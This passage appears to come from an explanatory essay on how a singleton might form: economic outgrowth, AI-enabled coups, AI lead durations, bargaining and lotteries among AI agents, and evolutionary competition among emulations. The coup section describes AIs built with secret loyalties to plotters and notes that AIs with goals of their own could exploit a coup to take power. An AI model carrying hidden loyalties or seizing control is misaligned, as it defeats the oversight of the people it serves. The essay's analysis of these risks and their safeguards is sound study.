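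Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries producing the other three quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution could take the United States alone to about 70%. The United States would still depend on foreign suppliers, above all for computer chips. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of the total, and it could reduce its losses by withdrawing gradually.

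Copying is a more serious obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American AI companies might make the most money by having their AIs instruct workers in German factories, but the new robots and much of the knowledge of how to build them would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology.

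The members of a winning bloc might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding promise might reassure them. The risk would be smaller within a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share after its rivals had caught up technologically. Forethought was unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

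Even a company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Forethought considered this unlikely. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might buy $1 trillion of machinery and have nine months before a competitor caught up. If the machinery could double itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion of it by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought expected a doubling time closer to a year at first, but later judged faster doubling more plausible if AIs had already improved greatly by automating AI research.

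### Seizing a state first

A singleton that grew out of one country might not have that country's values. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argued that AIs could remove this check by doing their work. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into AIs that the army later adopted. Or a few executives could keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

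To prevent such coups, they proposed that AIs refuse to help with them, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. These measures would preserve the old need for many people's consent. They would be hardest to enforce against those who already controlled both the AIs and the auditors.

Plotters who succeeded would rule only one country, not a singleton. But if that country led the world in AI, they could try to outgrow everyone else. They would be better placed to do so than an elected government because, with obedient AIs running the state and much of the economy, they could block any sale that let foreigners catch up. The values of a few dozen people could then become those of the whole world.

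However, the plotters might not keep the power they had won. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AIs to seize power for them and could hardly use humans to supervise the AIs at the same time. If the AIs had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent chance to pursue those goals.

### How long leads last at present

If current leads between AI developers are any guide, nobody is close to a decisive advantage. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch's data, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026,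 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

These figures understate how secure the leading companies were, because a company often broke its own record. Only nine of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's list of record-holders gave the lead to a different company. From 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, an OpenAI model held the record on all but 39 of 635 days. Google held it briefly twice, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it at the end of that period. Globaia, a website that charts the index on a slightly different scale, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release.

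The margins were often tiny. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 and the OpenAI model it displaced scored 161.7, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. The index also doesn't cover models that companies have built but not released, and a project racing for a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best model secret.

Countries are further apart than companies. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a later estimate of about six and a half months from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power for training would have produced a lead of about 13 months without distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's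 model. Distillation may therefore have halved the American lead, much as Hanson would have predicted. Epoch AI also found that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by even less, an average of four months since January 2026.

Leads in hardware seem more durable than leads in methods, because a rival can copy a method once it leaks but has to make or buy its own chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter drawing on Epoch's estimates, reports that the United States received 60–63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

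### Why a short lead might be enough

A lead of a few months matters little while everyone improves at the same moderate pace. It could matter much more if AIs took over AI research and sped it up. Shulman (2011) argued that rivals only a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind. He thought a state with a lead that large would be much more likely to be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely than a state with a single new generation of weapons.

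Suppose automation makes research ten times faster. A developer with a seven-week lead would make about 16 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, before its nearest rival automated its own research. A country with a seven-month lead would make nearly six years' worth, or 58 years' worth if research became 100 times faster. The rival would then speed up too, and it would eventually catch up if the leader ran out of discoveries to make, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country that was far enough ahead could stop its rivals from catching up by interfering with their AI projects.

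Faster research might also be easier to keep secret. Spies and departing employees can carry ideas from one human laboratory to another. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected such leaks to decline once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. On that view, the copying that has halved the American lead might stop when the lead matters most.

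But better AI research does not immediately produce better weapons or factories. JS Denain and Anson Ho objected that predictions of nanotechnology and other radical technologies often rest on AI progress alone and ignore how hard these things are to build (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Engineers must still test materials, pour concrete and find out why prototypes fail. If research became 100 times faster but construction only twice as fast, a seven-month lead would equal about 58 years of research at current speeds but only 14 months of construction.

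Rivals could also respond. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* opens with the common objection that other projects will never be far behind and that coalitions will form against the leader. Several followers who pooled their chips might overtake the leader, and a nuclear power that expected to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. Such responses take time to organise, and they work only if the followers notice the danger while they can still threaten the leader. Whether they would notice in time depends on how much automation speeds up research, how quickly the leader can turn the results into power, and how soon others find out. The length of present leads cannot settle this.

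### The accident of who wins

If a small lead at the right moment could decide the outcome, the winner might be whoever happened to be ahead that month. According to Epoch's list of record-holders, Google had the leading model in the first week of April 2025, and OpenAI had it by the end of that month. Google regained the lead in late November, OpenAI took it back before Christmas, and Anthropic took it in June 2026. A delayed shipment of chips, or a good idea that came a few weeks early, could change whose values shaped the future.

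The winner would be random in this sense, although the odds would be far from equal. A well-funded company in a country with most of the world's chips would have a much better chance than a poor one elsewhere. But funding and chips are not evidence of good values. A race may even favour worse values, because caution takes time. Suppose two developers are equally far along, and one spends two months checking that its AI will do what the developer wants. If a lead of seven weeks is enough to win, the other developer wins without knowing its AI's goals.

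People who want their own side to win often argue from military advantage. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its democratic allies must stay ahead. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that such arguments rest on several unstated premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. They also assume that the government would control the AI and that the country's rulers share its citizens' values. IAPS noted that an AI outside government control could disempower both the United States and China, whichever of them built it.

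### A victor who shares

A winner who need not bargain might still be generous. Suppose that the victor controls all 100 units of resources and has square-root utility, like the factions in the earlier example. Suppose also that it gives everyone else's utility, likewise the square root of their resources, a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The victor then does best by keeping about 99 units and giving away about 1. This lowers its own utility by half a per cent, from 10 to about 9.95, while the others get about a tenth of the utility they would get from having everything.

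If the victor controlled the whole output of the Sun, giving away one per cent would provide at least ten million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People who wanted long, comfortable and varied lives could have nearly all they wished for, and the victor would hardly notice the loss. The victor might also have selfish reasons to let them live in their own way. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself, since a world with only one way of doing things has no working alternative to learn from when that way fails.

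Such a singleton would still have the victor's values. The others would get a share because the victor happened to care about them, and the size of that share would depend on how much it cared. If the weight in the example fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the best gift would fall from about 1 unit to about 0.01. If the weight were zero, as it might be for a machine whose only goal was paperclips, the victor would give nothing, however little it would lose by giving.

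A victor that cares slightly about other people would also share nothing if it values every unit equally. If it valued a unit in their hands at a tenth of a unit in its own, however little they had, it would keep all 100 units. Someone who wanted as many temples as possible, for example, would see every galaxy left to other people as one without temples.

Other victors might have resources to spare but object to what people would do with them. A religious victor could feed unbelievers with a tiny share of its resources, yet find it intolerable to let them worship as they pleased. Some losers, such as those who wanted to save every animal from suffering or fill the universe with happy people, would regard getting 1% of the resources as a defeat.

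Finally, a victor can share wealth more safely than power. Resources that the losers control independently can become weapons, so a cautious victor might keep the armies, the data centres and the right to take everything back, while letting the losers live in luxury. They could be richer than anyone alive today and still have no way to make the victor keep its word.

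## Choosing one agent's values by lot

Two sides that are strong enough to bargain may still gain nothing from a compromise, because some goals are worthless when half achieved. Dai (2008) gave an example in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a follow-up to his post on merging. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. Both get 0 if they split the universe evenly or fight a war so destructive that neither can reach 60%. But if they toss a fair coin and the loser hands everything over, each has a 50% chance of success.

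The kind of merger Dai had proposed earlier doesn't help them. Suppose they build an AI that weights their goals equally, and it calculates that it would have a 95% chance of making enough paperclips or a 94% chance of making enough staples. It will make paperclips without tossing a coin first, because any chance of ending up with staples would lower its expected utility. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. Dai thought it should agree only if the merger gave it a chance of success close to 50%.

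That figure assumes the two AIs are evenly matched. Suppose instead that factions A and B have all-or-nothing goals, that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that any war has a 10% chance of destroying so much that the winner fails too. Fighting then gives A a 54% chance of success and B a 36% chance. Both would do better with any lottery that gave A a chance between 54% and 64%. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, with chances of total victory in place of shares.

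### Why a maximiser never prefers the draw

An agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a draw to both of its possible results. Let U(P) be its utility for paperclips and U(S) its utility for staples. A draw that picks paperclips with probability *p* is worth

*p* × U(P) + (1 − *p*) × U(S)

This is an average of two numbers, so it can't be larger than both. If U(P) is 0.8 and U(S) is 0.6, a fair draw is worth 0.7, and the agent would rather have paperclips for certain. If the two utilities are exactly equal, the draw is worth the same as either result. The agent might toss a coin, but it would have no reason to. A slightly more efficient way of bending wire into staples would break the tie, and the agent would make staples.

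The two AIs could avoid this by holding the draw before they build anything. They could hand their resources to a device they both trusted, which would toss the coin and build an AI with the winner's goal. That AI would be an ordinary maximiser and would never have to prefer a gamble. But the pair, considered as one agent, would still have chosen the draw over either of its possible results. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, and that an AI representing a group may need a broader idea of rationality.

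### How the shape of utility decides

Dai's AIs have extreme utility functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. For most goals, partial success has some value, and whether drawing lots is worthwhile depends on how utility grows with resources. The table compares the options for two equally strong sides whose utility functions have the same shape. Each side's utility is 1 if it has all the resources and 0 if it has none.

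| Shape of utility | Half for certain | Fair draw for everything | What a merged AI does if it maximises a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (square root) | 0.71 | 0.5 | Divides the resources, with more for the side that has the larger weight |
| Linear returns | 0.5 | 0.5 | Gives everything to the side with the larger weight |
| Increasing returns (square) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Gives everything to the side with the larger weight |

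Both sides prefer splitting to drawing lots when returns diminish, and prefer drawing lots when returns are quadratic, as in Tomasik's example of the growing mind. When returns are linear, splitting and drawing lots are worth the same, but a merged AI is worse for the side with less weight, which gets nothing even with 49% of the weight.

A draw is harder to justify if only one side has increasing returns. Suppose A's utility is the square of its share and B's is the square root of its share. A fair draw gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If B instead takes 26 of the 100 units for certain and A takes the other 74, B's utility is 0.51 and A's is 0.55, so both prefer this split to the draw.

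Sides with increasing returns also need a single large draw to gain much from a lottery. If two sides divided the universe into 100 equal regions and held a separate draw for each region, each side would win about 50. If each side's utility were the square of its share, each would then expect about 0.25, hardly more than from an even split.

Real values plausibly include some with diminishing returns, some with linear returns and some with increasing returns. Returns diminish for people who want a comfortable life, and for conservationists who want some of every species to survive, because they can meet their most important concerns first. Returns are closer to linear for people who want as many temples or happy people as possible. Returns increase for goals that partial success spoils. A sect that wants a world without idols may get little satisfaction from ridding half the world of them,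 and a would-be emperor may feel the same about half an empire.

These matches are guesses based on what people say they want. A utility function also has to represent which gambles they would accept, and a person who says that every life counts equally might still refuse to risk all those lives on a coin toss.

Agents with linear returns can sometimes do better than either splitting or drawing. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob, who must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. An even split gives Alice 50 cents and Bob $500 million, as does a fair draw on average. Alice does far better if Bob takes all the tokens and pays her from the proceeds. They could share the billion dollars equally, although one reader objected that this ignored Bob's better exchange rate. The trade depends on money,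 which both value. The paperclip AI and the staple AI have no such currency, because all the matter in the universe is already at stake.

### Disagreements about the facts

In Dai's other example, two AIs disagree about the facts. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, which they may try to open the next day. Each attempt costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of only 45%. It then expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, so it leaves the safe alone. The two AIs foresee this and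 refuse to merge.

The drought project in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem failed for a similar reason. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that the problem is hard to avoid. He assumed that each member of a group maximises expected utility by their own probabilities, that the group does so with a single set of probabilities and utilities, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the members differ enough, these assumptions can all hold only under a dictatorship, in which the group's preferences are those of one member.

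"Enough" here refers to a condition called affine independence, which roughly means that no member's probabilities or utilities are a blend of the others'. If the condition fails, other solutions may exist. A stricter unanimity rule requires the group to prefer whatever some members prefer and none opposes. Even a dictatorship breaks this rule, because the dictator may be indifferent to something that another member cares about.

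Mongin's result implies that if a merged agent must be a standard maximiser that respects its founders' unanimous wishes, it will have one founder's values. The founders must then decide whose, perhaps by lot, which is the choice they were trying to avoid. Mongin later noted that some writers had escaped the impossibility by dropping the unanimity rule, and others by dropping the requirement that the group be a standard maximiser.

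Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weakened the unanimity rule so that a group has to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where they agree on the probabilities. In their example, two gentlemen both prefer to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement gives an onlooker little reason to favour the duel. Under the weaker rule, a group can have a single set of beliefs and values that blends those of its members.

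Dai's AIs resemble the duellists. At most one of their guesses is right, so an onlooker who trusted them equally would think the merged AI was wise to leave the safe alone. But this wouldn't persuade the AIs to merge, since each expects to gain 0.7 by staying separate.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept the unanimity rule but let the parties hold different beliefs. He asked what plan two such parties should give a machine that would act for both. The plan had to be Pareto efficient, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Fixed weights of Harsanyi's kind guarantee this only if the parties have the same beliefs. Otherwise, the machine must use each party's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the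 machine has since observed.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80% chance of an early thaw, and B thinks there is a 40% chance. If the thaw comes early, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives A two thirds and B one third. If the thaw comes late, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which rescale to one quarter for A and three quarters for B. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but it revises each party's influence over the machine.

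The two sides have in effect made a bet that each considers favorable. Each expects an average weight of about 58% by its own estimate: 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ¼ for A, and 0.4 × ⅓ + 0.6 × ¾ for B.

The shifts accumulate. If A and B started with equal weight, and ten events then happened that A had thought were each twice as likely as B had, A's weight would grow to 1,024 times B's. A merger between equals could therefore end close to one party's rule, with events rather than a coin toss determining which party that is.

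*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a cake to show why fixed weights do worse. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either halve a cake or give one of them all of it. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Tossing a fair coin for the cake would be worth only 15 to each, so if they had the same beliefs, they would share it. But Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

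No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is less than a third, halves the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than two thirds. A disagreement about a colour that neither cares about can make a winner-takes-all bet attractive even to people with diminishing returns. But someone who thought red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each of them, which is less than they would get by sharing.

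Critch assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't change their own. In practice, Alice might wonder whether Bob had seen the cake. Critch suggested that she might then give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knew. He also acknowledged that parties could have reasons to misreport their beliefs, or to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights, because a machine that served only Alice would be efficient too.

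Giving more power to the side that forecasts better is also odd. A tyrant with excellent meteorologists would gain influence every time they predicted the weather correctly, though the weather has no bearing on whether his aims are good. Critch granted that the result is a little counterintuitive, and suggested that a person whose mind worked this way might experience the shifting weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

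### Why a lottery encourages honesty

Many schemes for combining values give people a reason to lie about what they want. A lottery can remove that reason. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that almost nothing else can under rules where voters rank a finite list of options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of being chosen. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking.

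Suppose a voting rule is strategy-proof, chooses among at least three options, and never picks an option when there is another that every voter prefers. Gibbard proved that the rule must be a random dictatorship. It picks one voter, with odds that don't depend on the ballots, and adopts that voter's first choice.

Voters have no reason to lie under a random dictatorship, because a ballot matters only if the draw picks it, and then its first choice wins. Some other rules are strategy-proof but fail the remaining condition. For example, a rule could pick two options at random and let the majority choose between them. Nobody would gain by lying, but every voter might prefer a third option to both.

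*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl 2015) points out that the only random dictatorship that treats all voters equally is the one that gives them the same odds. Gibbard's conditions also allow unequal odds, so factions A and B could agree on 60% and 40%. But Gibbard's theorem concerns only lies about preferences, so a faction could still gain by bluffing about the size of its army while the two sides negotiated the odds.

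Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but the group may miss good compromises. Suppose that A and B each rate their own rule at 1, a shared constitution at 0.7 and the other's rule at 0. A fair draw is worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer the constitution. But a random dictatorship can't select it, because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard also considered a stronger requirement, that the rule never produce a lottery that every voter would exchange for some other lottery. The only strategy-proof rules that meet this requirement make the same voter dictator every time. He considered random dictatorship a grossly defective way for a community to decide.

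Relaxing the honesty condition may not help much. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers rules that need to discourage lying only by voters with certain utility functions. If these include voters who are nearly indifferent between their first and second choices, and the rule must still avoid any option that everyone ranks below some other option, it can be at most slightly more decisive than a random dictatorship in which each voter is equally likely to be chosen. So if 90 of 100 voters had the same favourite, the rule couldn't guarantee that option much more than a 90% chance.

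Gibbard's voters can't declare ties, but a singleton's founders might be indifferent about a great deal. A winner who cared only about the Milky Way might not mind who settled the other galaxies. Random serial dictatorship makes use of this indifference by putting the voters in a random order, letting the first narrow the options to their favourites, letting the second choose among those, and so on. The procedure is strategy-proof, and it never picks an option if another would be better for some voters and worse for none. But Brandl showed that no extension of random dictatorship to voters who can declare ties is both strategy-proof and efficient by a stricter test, which compares whole lotteries instead of single outcomes.

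### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

A merged agent could prefer a draw if it combined its founders' utilities differently. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to a group of methods, including Nash's bargaining rule, that tend to maximise a geometric average. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product, so it is zero if either number is zero.

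Suppose the merged agent in Dai's first example can achieve either goal for certain. Making paperclips gives one founder a utility of 1 and the other 0, so the geometric average is 0. The same is true of making staples. A fair draw gives each founder an expected utility of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and the agent strictly prefers the draw. Geometric averaging also leads to the right choice for each shape in the table. The agent splits the resources if returns diminish, prefers a draw if they increase, and is indifferent if they are linear.

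The weights can be unequal. If the paperclip side has a weight of 0.6 and the staple side has 0.4, the agent chooses the probability of paperclips, *p*, that maximises *p*^0.6 × (1 − *p*)^0.4. The maximum is at *p* = 0.6, so each side's probability of winning equals its weight. If the agent maximised a weighted sum instead, it would always choose paperclips.

This method violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. Under the axiom, an agent's preference between two options shouldn't change when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. The geometric agent is indifferent between certain paperclips and certain staples, since both score 0. Mixing a 50% chance of staples into each turns the first option into a fair draw between paperclips and staples, which scores 0.5, but leaves the second as certain staples. The agent now prefers the first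 option, which violates the axiom.

Breaking the axiom creates a practical problem after the draw. Suppose staples win. If the agent then scored its options afresh, making staples would score 0 and another draw would score 0.5, so it would keep drawing and never make anything. To avoid this, it must count the chance the paperclip side already had and carry out the plan that looked best before the draw. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can give up the axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, which builds the idea from simpler pieces, reports that many questions remain open.

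The method also depends on where each founder's scale starts, because adding a constant to either number changes the product. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests measuring each party's utility from what it would get without a trade, and using this kind of bargaining instead of the weighted sum in Critch's framework. That would protect each party's fallback, but the parties would first have to agree on what the fallbacks were.

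### Staking the future on one result

A fair draw can have a terrible result, and a singleton might make that result permanent. Suppose ten equally strong parties want to settle who will rule, and one of them wants to end all life. If they divide the world and each can defend its share, life continues in nine tenths of it. If they draw lots for the whole world, there is a 10% chance that life ends everywhere. Parties with all-or-nothing goals might accept that risk, since a tenth of the world would be useless to them. But everyone outside the agreement, including people not yet born, would face the same risk with no chance of winning the draw.

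Reserving something for the losers could limit the damage. If the winner of a draw between two factions took 90 of the 100 units and the loser kept 10, factions with square-root utility would each expect a utility of 0.63, compared with 0.5 from a draw for everything. Factions with linear utility would still expect 0.5. Factions with quadratic utility would expect only 0.41, so this protection would hurt the factions with the most to gain from a draw.

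Separate draws for many regions would also reduce the risk. With 100 equal regions and even odds, each side would usually win between 40 and 60 of them, so neither would be likely to lose nearly everything. Sides with linear utility would have the same expected utility either way, but sides with quadratic utility would still prefer a single draw.

The parties could instead agree on a few things that no winner may do, such as ending all life. The nine parties that wanted life to continue would accept this rule. The tenth would then have no reason to join the draw, so the others would have to be strong enough to restrain it without its consent.

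## The case that selection and self-organisation would set the values

Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, yet farming spread until nearly everyone lived by it. A field could feed more people than the same area of wild land, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this history to introduce the idea of an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

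An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition, and some futures with plenty of competition aren't evolutionary. Elections and markets don't count as evolutionary if somebody set them up for a purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied doesn't count either, because Assadi treats as chosen any outcome that the strongest parties might have agreed on beforehand.

Mergers, conquests and lotteries all start with parties that already have values. Competition can first change which parties remain to bargain and what they value. A singleton that formed afterwards might merge the survivors' values fairly, but nobody would have chosen which parties survived.

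According to Assadi, three things could stop this process. A world government could ban advantageous practices that nobody wants, a group of strong powers could agree to avoid them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. Suppose someone gives each of these a 50% chance of failing, given that those before it have failed. If an evolutionary future is certain once all three have failed, that person must give it a probability of at least one in eight.

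Competition can look weaker in modern life than it is. Many countries survive despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi suggests two reasons why countries might not always be able to survive such costly policies. First, incomes can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and population growth might eventually push them back towards subsistence. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out the customs that suit each stage badly, but competition would have time to do this if progress slowed.

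### A race across space

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlers spreading between the stars. He mainly wanted to know whether such a wave could have passed the Earth without leaving obvious traces, but his model also predicts which settlers would come to dominate the frontier.

In the model, ships land at a star, build a colony and launch more ships. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce claims on territory far ahead of the frontier. The settlers have varied or changeable values, and each colony acts on its own. Hanson argued that after enough generations, the only settlers left at the leading edge would be those who advanced at the fastest speed anyone could sustain.

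Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 ships. Each ship takes 20 years to travel 10 light years, and one in 500 survives the trip. The colony then founds two others on average, and its line advances 10 light years every 120 years. A colony that launches 700 ships after 80 years founds only 1.4 others on average, but its line covers the same distance every 100 years and gets ahead. A colony that launches 500 ships after 65 years founds one other on average, and its line covers the distance every 85 years. A colony that launched any earlier would found fewer than one other on average, and its line would die out.

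The settlers at the frontier therefore behave as if they were solving this problem:

maximise *x* / *T*, subject to *N* / *A* ≥ 1

Here *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *N* is the number of ships each colony launches, and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive.

This leaves nothing for any other purpose. If a frontier colony in the example spent a tenth of its resources on music, it would launch 450 ships instead of 500 and found an average of 0.9 successor colonies. If each generation did the same, the colony's expected number of descendants at the frontier after 50 generations would be about 0.005. It could keep its music and still launch 500 ships by growing for longer before each launch, but then it would fall behind the frontier.

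The race would also be extremely wasteful, because almost everything a colony built would be lost on the way to the next star. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He expected settlers left behind the frontier to keep their ancestors' preferences and chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

How widely the result applies depends on how many generations the race has. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's ships make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Launches directly to distant destinations would involve only a few generations, and competition might favour different strategies.

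Patient settlers could also weaken the selection of values. People who wanted happy worlds might copy the fastest settlers' behaviour until the race ended, then build those worlds. They would have to pass that goal down for thousands of generations without acting on it. Human families have never managed this, but digital minds that could store exact copies of their goals might.

Finally, Hanson admitted that his model mostly left out slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left behind. A wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Slower settlers could therefore end up with much of settled space if the first wave left them enough to live on, which the speed of the frontier doesn't determine.

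In Hanson's later work (2008), the settlers' character depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton formed before the first launch could set rules for every ship, but one formed afterwards would first have to catch up with the frontier.

### Minds that give up what doesn't pay

Competition could have similar effects without anyone leaving Earth. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers a world of minds that run on computers and can copy themselves and change their own design. Suppose that some of them enjoy music, jokes and idle conversation, and others only work. If the workers earn more and spend their earnings on copying themselves, they will soon make up most of the population, even if nobody harms the others.

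Bostrom's workers might at least be conscious. In another of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do each job better. Each replacement makes sense for the mind that makes it, but if consciousness depends on the replaced parts, the result might be a rich and inventive economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Assadi compares such losses to whales' ancestors losing their feet.

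One objection is that humans also evolved under competition, yet ended up with music and jokes. Bostrom's answer was that these may have helped people compete in the past, for example by showing their intelligence to possible mates or allies. A mind that could prove its abilities by letting others inspect a copy of its code would not need to be witty. It is much harder to judge whether consciousness would also stop being useful, because nobody knows what it does for us now.

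Bostrom's remedy was a singleton that changed what competition rewards. *What is a Singleton?* describes this as reshaping the population's fitness function, the rule that determines which kinds of agent multiply. One way to do this would be to tax minds that only work and pay the proceeds to those that also enjoy themselves. But the people who wanted such a tax would have to introduce it while they still had the power to.

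### Workers who accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described one trait that this kind of competition might reward. He considered emulations, computer models of particular human brains that could do almost any job a person can. Companies could save an emulation when it was rested, undistracted and working at its best, then start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

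Deletion would also make training more efficient. Trainers could try different methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performer as a template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could test a copy's loyalty just as thoroughly, and delete each worker before experience changed its values.

An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. One that cared only about the shared aims of its group would agree to be replaced, and Shulman called a group of such emulations a superorganism. A superorganism would be equally competitive whatever made its members willing to be replaced. Some people already think that a copy made last night would be them, and that deletion would therefore be no worse than forgetting a day. Others would die for a cause as long as someone else could carry it on.

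Market competition would then favour the superorganisms. Emulations are cheap to copy, so people would keep making them until wages barely covered the cost of running one. For example, an ordinary emulation might earn $10 an hour on a computer that costs $10 an hour to rent. If a member of a superorganism earns $12 an hour on the same computer, its group can offer $11 in rent and still profit, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford the computer it needs to run.

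Shulman thought that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country that banned such practices could soon become much weaker than one that allowed them. Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in war. If a surprise attack would completely destroy an enemy but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, people who valued their own lives would see this as a catastrophe. A superorganism could copy its survivors onto new machines and treat the losses as routine deletions.

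Superorganisms could still have many goals, because competition would reward willingness to die for the group whether the group was devoted to a religion, a company or the welfare of animals. Their goals would depend largely on whose brains people scanned first, so Shulman recommended choosing and training the early emulations carefully. He also thought that superorganisms might agree to form a singleton, with joint teams of inspectors, to protect themselves from the same competition. Its values would be a compromise between the groups that had already beaten everyone else.

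### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought that Shulman had overestimated how far value-sharing would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that winning systems in biology and business share values closely on small scales, such as a brain or a team, but much less on larger ones, such as a species or a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may diverge as they do. Finding and removing these differences might take a lot of resources.

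Making everyone a copy of one mind would have disadvantages too. The emulation with the best average performance across all tasks may be worse at each task than a specialist. If each specialist learns on the job, combining what they have learned in one mind may be difficult. If evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as it usefully could, making them more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

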